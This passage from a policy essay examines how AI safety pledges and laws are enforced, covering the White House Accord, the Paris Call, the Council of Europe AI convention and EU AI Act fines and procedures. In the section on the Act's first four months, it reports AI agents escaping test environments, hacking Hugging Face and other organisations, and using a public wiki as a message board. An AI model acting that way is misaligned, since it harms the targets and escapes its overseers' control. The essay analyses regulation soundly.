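These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most of the Seoul commitments, because on 1 January a company will either have an outside auditor or not. The auditor's task is less certain, since companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards are ready, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules but has no common minimum to compare them with. The auditor may also lack independence if the company chooses and pays it. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets those auditors' duties and regulators can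 punish negligence.

An auditor's findings also need legal consequences. If an auditor reports in 2027 that a company's controls are inadequate, the company can ignore the report without breaking any law. That could change, since the White House is considering making the accord binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A legislature could then attach penalties to audits that companies already know how to carry out.

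### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November, Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. The declaration stayed open to other signatories. A version that the Dutch government published the next day added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan.

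The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI joined the Paris Call.

The developers' main promises concern disclosure, testing and shutdown. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could argue that refusing is consistent with its existing practice.

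Developers make a firmer commitment on shutdown, promising to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters because a model can cause harm inside a company before its release. An inspector could test these mechanisms, but the signatories did not appoint one.

Other commitments depend on decisions that governments have yet to make. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which adds little in a country without such standards. They also recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch version lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits the word, and neither describes how verification would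 work.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement. It sets no common limit on risk and no deadline for the companies' promises, so two developers could accept very different levels of risk and both claim to comply. The signatories did agree to work towards a common framework for evaluating models and to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare companies more easily than they could with the Hiroshima reports. Macron later suggested making market access depend on these principles, but someone would first have to turn them into duties.

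Companies have kept signing new pledges. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

### What a broken pledge can cost

A company that breaks a pledge can still lose customers, staff, investment or government contracts, and a regulator may treat the pledge as a deceptive statement. Critics have damaged companies' reputations. More than 1,000 people signed a statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It is not known whether Anthropic has lost business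 as a result.

OpenAI lost staff in a similar dispute. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received that share. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team and went on releasing models, though departures like this can hurt a company that depends on a small number of researchers.

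Investors could respond to a broken safety pledge by selling their shares, voting against directors or refusing new funding, but there is no well-known case of them doing so to a frontier developer. Their power is limited at Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the founders control most of the votes, and at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg does. Investors also stand to profit from a faster release. They have more legal leverage when a company goes public, because US law lets them sue over material falsehoods in the documents it files to sell its shares.

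Governments can write pledges into procurement contracts or refuse to buy from companies that break them, but they can also use their buying power to punish a company for insisting on a safety limit. In the most prominent use of this power against an AI developer, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to rehear the case.

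Laws against deceptive statements are the closest thing these pledges have to a formal penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, and has done so over claims about AI products. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. None of these cases involved a frontier safety pledge, and no regulator is publicly known to have penalised a developer for breaking one.

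The FTC's case against Facebook shows how such a penalty could grow. In 2012 the company settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and accepted an order but paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order. An AI developer might likewise escape a fine for its first broken promise, then face a large one if it broke the resulting order.

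To bring such a case, a regulator has to show that a statement misled people. It can use a company's records to disprove the claim "We test every model before release," but a promise to support outside testing "where appropriate" is much harder to disprove. A company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it may not have deceived anyone. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague pledges or none.

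## The Council of Europe convention: a binding treaty without sanctions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, but includes all 27 EU countries. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first AI treaty designed to legally bind the states that join. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, but it has not entered into force because too few signatories have ratified it.

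A government that joins the treaty cannot rewrite its terms alone, the way Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause. But the treaty contains no penalty for a government that breaks its commitments.

### A framework instead of detailed rules

In 2019, the Council of Europe's ministers asked for a study of a possible AI treaty. The committee that carried it out considered an ordinary convention, which would contain specific obligations and give rights directly to people and companies, and a framework convention, which would leave states wide discretion. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the committee's three arguments for a framework: detailed rules might be premature, states would join a looser treaty more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

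The 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Civil society and industry representatives could observe the plenary sessions, but a closed drafting group handled the contested points. CAIDP and three other organisations protested against their exclusion from that group in January 2023, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

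Stoyanova compared the published drafts with the final text and concluded that the negotiators had weakened its protections, notably by regulating private companies only indirectly. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had earlier asked for a binding treaty that addressed everyone involved in AI and included mechanisms to ensure it was implemented, but it still welcomed the finished draft.

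### What a party has to do

Most of the treaty's obligations begin with the words "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". A party therefore promises to have suitable laws and procedures, which it may already have. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), suitable measures can include guidance and other texts with no legal force. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it shows what the drafters had in mind.

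Article 8 requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", including ways to identify AI-generated content. The explanatory report suggests keeping records of where training data came from, how developers trained and tested a system, and what they did to reduce its risks. It also allows parties to weigh disclosure against trade secrets and national security. A government that required few of these records could still argue that its rules were adequate.

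Under Article 9, each party must ensure accountability for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters wanted decisions to be traceable to a particular person or organisation. A party can meet this duty through civil liability, criminal law or administrative procedures, and the treaty does not determine who is liable for which kind of harm.

The remedies in Article 14 come closest to specific duties. They apply to AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. Each party must ensure that relevant information about these systems and their use is documented, that affected people can get enough of it to contest decisions the systems made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to a competent authority. Each party decides what "significantly" and "substantially" mean, within the limits of human rights law.

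Article 16, on risk management, requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, with documentation, continued monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Parties must also assess whether any uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. The treaty leaves that judgment to each party, so a government that considers a ban and rejects it has met this duty.

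The EU's data protection supervisor criticised the draft in March 2024 for its lack of clear prohibitions, according to CAIDP. Stoyanova replies to a related complaint, that the treaty does not sort AI systems by risk as the EU's AI Act does. She thinks this makes the obligations more abstract but not necessarily weaker. Her argument is fair on scope, since a general obligation can cover a dangerous system that nobody thought to list. It is less convincing on enforcement, because an outsider can easily check whether a country has banned a listed practice, but has to argue about whether its measures are "appropriate".

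### The choice on private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

By October 2026, three signatories had declared how they would deal with private companies, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record. Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which already allows regulators to fine companies. Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

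Ukraine's promise could commit it to very little, since the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures as a way to meet the obligation. When Ukraine signed, the Odessa Journal reported that the treaty placed special emphasis on voluntary implementation in the private sector. Ukraine may go further, as its digital ministry announced that a working group would draft an AI law during 2026, according to The Public's *Ukraine is drafting a specific law on artificial intelligence*.

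Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants in Norway, the EU and Ukraine. In Norway and the EU it should face rules that reflect the treaty's principles. Ukraine's government could encourage it to sign a code of conduct and argue that this was enough to comply with the treaty. A party can amend its declaration at any time without the others' consent, so Norway could later move to Ukraine's position without leaving the treaty.

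### Security, defence and research

The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international human rights law. Under the explanatory report's narrow reading of this exemption, the treaty still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. But the treaty sets up no international body to review a government's claim that a surveillance system serves national security. That review is left to national courts and, for Council of Europe members, the European Court of Human Rights.

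The negotiators kept the exemption, although civil society groups had warned in September 2023 that such an exemption could help authoritarian governments. The groups wanted the treaty either not to mention national security or to treat it only as a ground for restricting rights, with each restriction clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate.

The third exemption covers research and development on AI systems that are "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This matters most for frontier models, whose developers could argue that a training run is exempt, even if it produces a model with dangerous capabilities, because nobody outside the company can use the model yet. The shutdown commitment in the voluntary Paris Call, by contrast, covers training and internal use. The convention does call for parties to exchange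 information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

### Reports, meetings and negotiation

Parties would learn about each other's compliance mainly from self-reporting. Each must report within two years of becoming a party, and "periodically" after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. The treaty provides for no inspections and no independent experts to check the reports. The Council of Europe's earlier convention against human trafficking has stronger monitoring, with a group of independent experts that visits countries and publishes its findings.

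The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. It has no fixed schedule and meets when the Council of Europe's secretary general considers it necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the Council's main decision-making body, requests it. The Conference can identify problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, although the drafters expected parties to take them into account in good faith. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a government that fears scrutiny can withhold its agreement to a demanding review process.

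The convention leaves closer supervision to national bodies. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent and impartial mechanism to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The explanatory report allows parties to place these functions inside a government department if they are independent enough in practice. The mechanism oversees the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so if a parliament passes a weak law, the national body's main job is to enforce it.

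Two parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. If both agree, they can take the dispute to the Conference, which can help them settle but cannot impose a decision. The treaty has no clause giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction.

None of the treaty's 36 articles allows the other parties to fine a government or suspend it for failing to comply. The nearest provision, Article 23(8), allows the Conference to restrict a party's participation if that party loses its membership of the Council of Europe for seriously violating its basic commitments to human rights and the rule of law. Similar measures can apply to a non-member if the Committee of Ministers cuts off relations with it for similar reasons.

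Expulsion is a response to extreme cases. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights six months later (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). A government that merely neglected its AI obligations would probably keep its seat in the Conference.

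The other parties could still use the general tools of international law, such as demanding that the government stop its breach. Suspending the treaty would make little sense, because people who had no part in the breach would lose protection.

A party can also leave easily, on a little over three months' notice, far less than the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months. The treaty allows only one reservation, which lets a federal state's central government accept the obligations for itself and merely encourage its states or provinces to follow. In the United States this could leave much AI regulation outside the treaty, because states have passed most of the country's AI laws.

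Parties could add penalties later, but an amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it. A protocol would be more practical because it could bind just the states that wanted penalties.

### One ratification out of five

The treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including three Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. In October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gave the same count in September. There is no public record of another ratification by early December.

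The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from the Council's member states. No EU country has signed separately, which leaves 15 Council members that have signed and could ratify, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

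If four of them ratified before the end of 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and the EU's first report would be due two years later. Four ratifications by then are unlikely. Switzerland's government has decided to ratify, but it will not begin consulting on the necessary legislation until spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, OFCOM.

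Some websites wrongly reported that the treaty had entered into force in November 2025, or would do so then. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified the treaty. None of the four had ratified it, and France has not signed in its own name.

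Of the two leading AI powers, the United States signed the treaty in September 2024 but has not ratified it, and China took no part in the negotiations. China could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

### A benefit claimant in Norway

Suppose Norway has ratified the treaty and it is in force. A city welfare office then stops a woman's housing benefit because an AI system flagged her as a likely fraudster, and her letter from the office gives no reasons.

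She first has to find out that the office used AI. Norway must ensure that affected people get information about the system, but only "where appropriate and applicable", so she may have to ask. A PACE committee has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

Once she knows, she can ask for enough information to contest the decision, such as a list of the factors the system used. The office might refuse, arguing that an employee made the final decision and the system did not "substantially" inform it. Norwegian law would have to settle that point. She could then complain to the competent authority, perhaps the data protection regulator, and ask for a person to review the decision.

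If the complaint failed, she could go to court. She would probably rely on Norwegian legislation rather than the treaty, because the treaty requires governments to provide remedies but doesn't specify what a judge should award. A court might order the office to reconsider her case or restore the benefit.

If Norway had never created these remedies, she could not complain to the Conference of the Parties, because the treaty has no procedure for individual complaints. After trying the Norwegian courts, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which would decide whether Norway had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, for example her right to privacy or protection against discrimination. The court could order Norway to pay her compensation. Stoyanova argues that the AI convention's principles could help shape how human rights standards develop, so the treaty might indirectly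 strengthen her case. A claimant in Canada or Japan would not have this option, because neither country is a party to the European Convention.

If a private landlord's AI system had rejected her as a tenant, she should have similar protection in Norway because of its declaration. Under Ukraine's current declaration, the landlord might have only a voluntary code to follow.

### Whether national enforcement is enough

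Critics of the treaty can point out that governments report on themselves to other governments, which have little reason to embarrass an ally. A negligent government risks little more than bad publicity, and only if someone reads its report closely.

Defenders can reply that national courts and regulators do most of the enforcement of human rights treaties, which have never depended mainly on governments punishing each other. Courts and regulators can also order remedies that a conference of diplomats could not. In 2020, for instance, the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The judges relied on the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights and on British data protection and equality law. The force later resumed using the technology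 under revised rules.

This reply depends on a government obeying its courts and having given them rules to apply. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a protester's rights when police used facial recognition to find and arrest him in Moscow. By then Russia had left the court's system and refused to carry out new judgments, so the ruling had little practical effect.

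National enforcement is fairly strong in the EU and Norway, but little of that is due to the AI convention. The EU would have the AI Act and its data protection rules without the convention. Norway already applies the EU's data protection law, which gives people some rights to challenge fully automated decisions and lets regulators fine companies.

Switzerland provides better evidence for the convention's defenders. It has no general AI law, and its government is drafting rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment to implement the convention. So a treaty without penalties has already prompted work on binding national law. But Switzerland also plans to meet some of its obligations through industry standards and voluntary commitments, and its communications office has published a guide to help companies write their own codes of conduct.

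## The EU AI Act: fines and market bans that reach foreign developers

The EU, so far the only signatory to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, will apply it to companies through its own AI Act. The Act, which became law in 2024, has the penalties that the convention lacks. National authorities enforce most of its rules on AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products.

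### What developers must do

The Act places its duties on a model's provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

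Models with systemic risk are the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. A Commission press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has very many users, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding designation by stopping training just short of 10^25 operations.

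Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including adversarially, and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. Providers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

A company and a regulator could easily disagree about what counts as undue delay. A Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 gives specific deadlines. A company that signs it should send a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and within ten days for a death.

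Signing the Code is voluntary, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. But providers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign must show this some other way. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Most of these companies had made similar promises in Seoul, but no one had the authority to check whether they kept them.

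### Why a company with no European office is covered

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It covers a Californian or Chinese company that sells online access to its model to customers in France, even if the company has no staff or property in Europe. The rule for AI systems, the products built on models, also covers a foreign company if organisations in the EU use its system's output (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

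A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documentation and responds to the AI Office. This gives the Commission a contact but does not guarantee the company will pay a fine. The Commission can collect through the courts of EU countries, which can seize assets there, but American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines.

Foreign companies pay fines because they want to keep selling in Europe. Their European customers owe them money that a court could seize, and the Commission can take a model off the market if its provider ignores the rules. This is what Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting, applied to a company instead of a state. It doesn't work against a developer that has never sold in the EU or is willing to leave.

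### From a first question to a fine

Suppose a Californian developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion learns that hackers have stolen the weights of its best model. It tells nobody, because disclosure would delay a product launch and cost it €200 million.

The AI Office would probably begin with a "technical compliance dialogue", which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the European Commission's first tool of choice. Its staff were already holding these dialogues before they had any power to punish. They may use their formal powers if dialogue is not enough. In this case, the company might describe its security in general terms and leave out the theft.

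The next step is a request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand documents such as security reports and test results. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine for failing to respond. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that does so to hide a breach commits a second offence, which may be easier to prove than the original breach.

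If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the company's own employees have. Access to the infrastructure would be the most useful, since the breach concerns security and not the model's behaviour. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to prepare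 its model for their tests.

The Commission can appoint outside experts as evaluators. When it does, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the companies hire their own auditors.

Once it finds a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first invite the provider to a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

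These steps take time, so the implementing regulation also allows interim measures, which are urgent orders made before a final finding of breach. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before the company has fully responded. The stolen weights might justify such an order if the model could help people make weapons, though taking the original off the market would not retrieve the copy. A company might also challenge the order by arguing that the Commission gave itself this power, since the Act as adopted in 2024 had no article on interim measures against model providers.

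To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can then see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission then closes the case or issues a decision.

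The Commission therefore both investigates and decides cases, and the main check on it is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Challenging a fine does not automatically suspend payment, although in competition cases the Commission lets companies provide a bank guarantee instead until the court rules. These challenges can take years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position, and lost its final appeal in the case in 2024.

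### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years begin when it ends. The five years restart each time the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a decision is before the court.

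If the Californian developer reported the theft in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032 to fine it for the delay. An information request in March 2030 would extend this to March 2035, and further requests could extend it to March 2037 at the latest. Once a decision to fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect the money, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

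These periods are generous for an ordinary investigation, but an AI model may be obsolete long before they expire. A late fine could then punish the developer without protecting anyone from the model.

### What the largest fine would deter

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The largest possible fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is that turnover,

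maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the ceiling stays at €15 million, which is 30% of turnover for a company that sells €50 million a year. The ceiling rises with turnover for larger companies, so the Californian developer, with a turnover of €20 billion, could be fined at most €600 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion.

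Basing the cap on the previous year's turnover favours companies that are growing fast, as AI developers often are. If the developer's sales had quadrupled from €5 billion the year before, its fine would be capped at €150 million instead of €600 million. A laboratory with almost no sales faces a fine of at most €15 million, however much it has raised from investors.

The developer gains €200 million by hiding the theft, so a penalty deters it only if the probability of the penalty times its full cost, p × F, exceeds that amount. With a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine, the developer's expected loss is €150 million, so it does better by staying silent. To deter it, the chance of the fine would have to exceed one in three, or the developer's turnover would have to be above about €26.7 billion.

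If a company has a one-in-four chance of being fined, the maximum fine deters only breaches that gain it less than 0.75% of its annual turnover, or under three days' sales. Fines will usually deter less than this, because the Commission must keep each one proportionate to the breach and will not often impose the maximum.

Market withdrawal can make up the difference. Suppose the developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or €4 billion a year, and the Commission bans its main model for six months. The developer loses €2 billion in sales. If half of that would have been profit, the ban costs it €1 billion, and adding the fine brings F to €1.6 billion. With a one-in-four chance of this penalty, the expected loss is €400 million, twice the gain. If only a quarter of fines came with such a ban, the expected loss would be about €212 million, still slightly more than the gain.

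A ban is also much harder to impose than a fine, because European businesses that depend on the model would suddenly lose it and complain to the same governments that want European companies to use more AI. Bans don't work well on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even if the provider stops distributing the weights, it cannot recall the copies people already have.

### The first four months

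The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had sent information requests but had not publicly announced any formal proceeding, interim measure, market restriction or fine under those powers.

The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported that it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some of them had not published the required summary of their training data, which is the easiest breach to establish because it only requires checking whether the summary is on the company's website.

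The Commission's first serious case arose from AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organisations.

A smaller incident tested the reporting duty. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it. On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission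 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

In October the Commission sent formal requests to both companies. The AI Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

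Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Four months without a fine under the AI Act is not evidence of weak enforcement. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of gaining the power to do so, but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph argues that the early investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously.

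### Tests, internal models and older models

The two companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption leaves the Commission no power over testing.

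The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Providers would also find it harder to invoke the exemption for a test of a model already on sale.

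OpenAI could also base a defence on timing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, noted that the Hugging Face hack came days before the Commission's powers began. The duties had applied since August 2025, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct before the article on fines applied. The Commission could answer that poor risk management continued after that date.

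It is similarly unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's preamble suggests that such a model is not on the market if its use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A preamble can help a court interpret a law but does not itself create duties. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model inside the company, use it to speed up its research, and argue that it has no duties to the AI Office for that model. If a court agreed, the Act would not cover some of the most dangerous models until their developers chose to sell them.

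Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. This later deadline applies to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which the company trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and released in July 2024. The extra time matters little for models that companies will soon retire, but people can keep using open-weight models like this one for years.

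### Staff and political pressure

Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

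Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, since a handful of developers account for most of the systemic risk. The office has set up channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public and for businesses that build on the models. An employee could prove the Californian developer's breach by handing over an incriminating email, which would cost less than a long evaluation.

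More staff would help only if they could check what companies tell them. Several European AI policy groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and test results, according to Uuk. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The AI Office was still seeking outside advice on evaluations that month, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on models with systemic risk.

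The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in 2026 under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025, the United States had already banned Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. Such threats lower p in the deterrence condition, because a company may expect the Commission to drop a strong case to avoid tariffs. The Google fine is some evidence that the Commission doesn't always back down, but it has never banned a leading American model, which would be a far larger step.

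The pressure may ease. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI, and the EU has since renewed its push for global rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees cooperation with Congress as an opportunity for talks on such rules but does not expect quick results.

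### Whether other countries will follow

Supporters of the Act hope its influence will extend beyond the EU. The law professor Anu Bradford calls such influence the "Brussels effect". Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because running separate versions of a product costs more, or other governments may copy the rules into their own laws.

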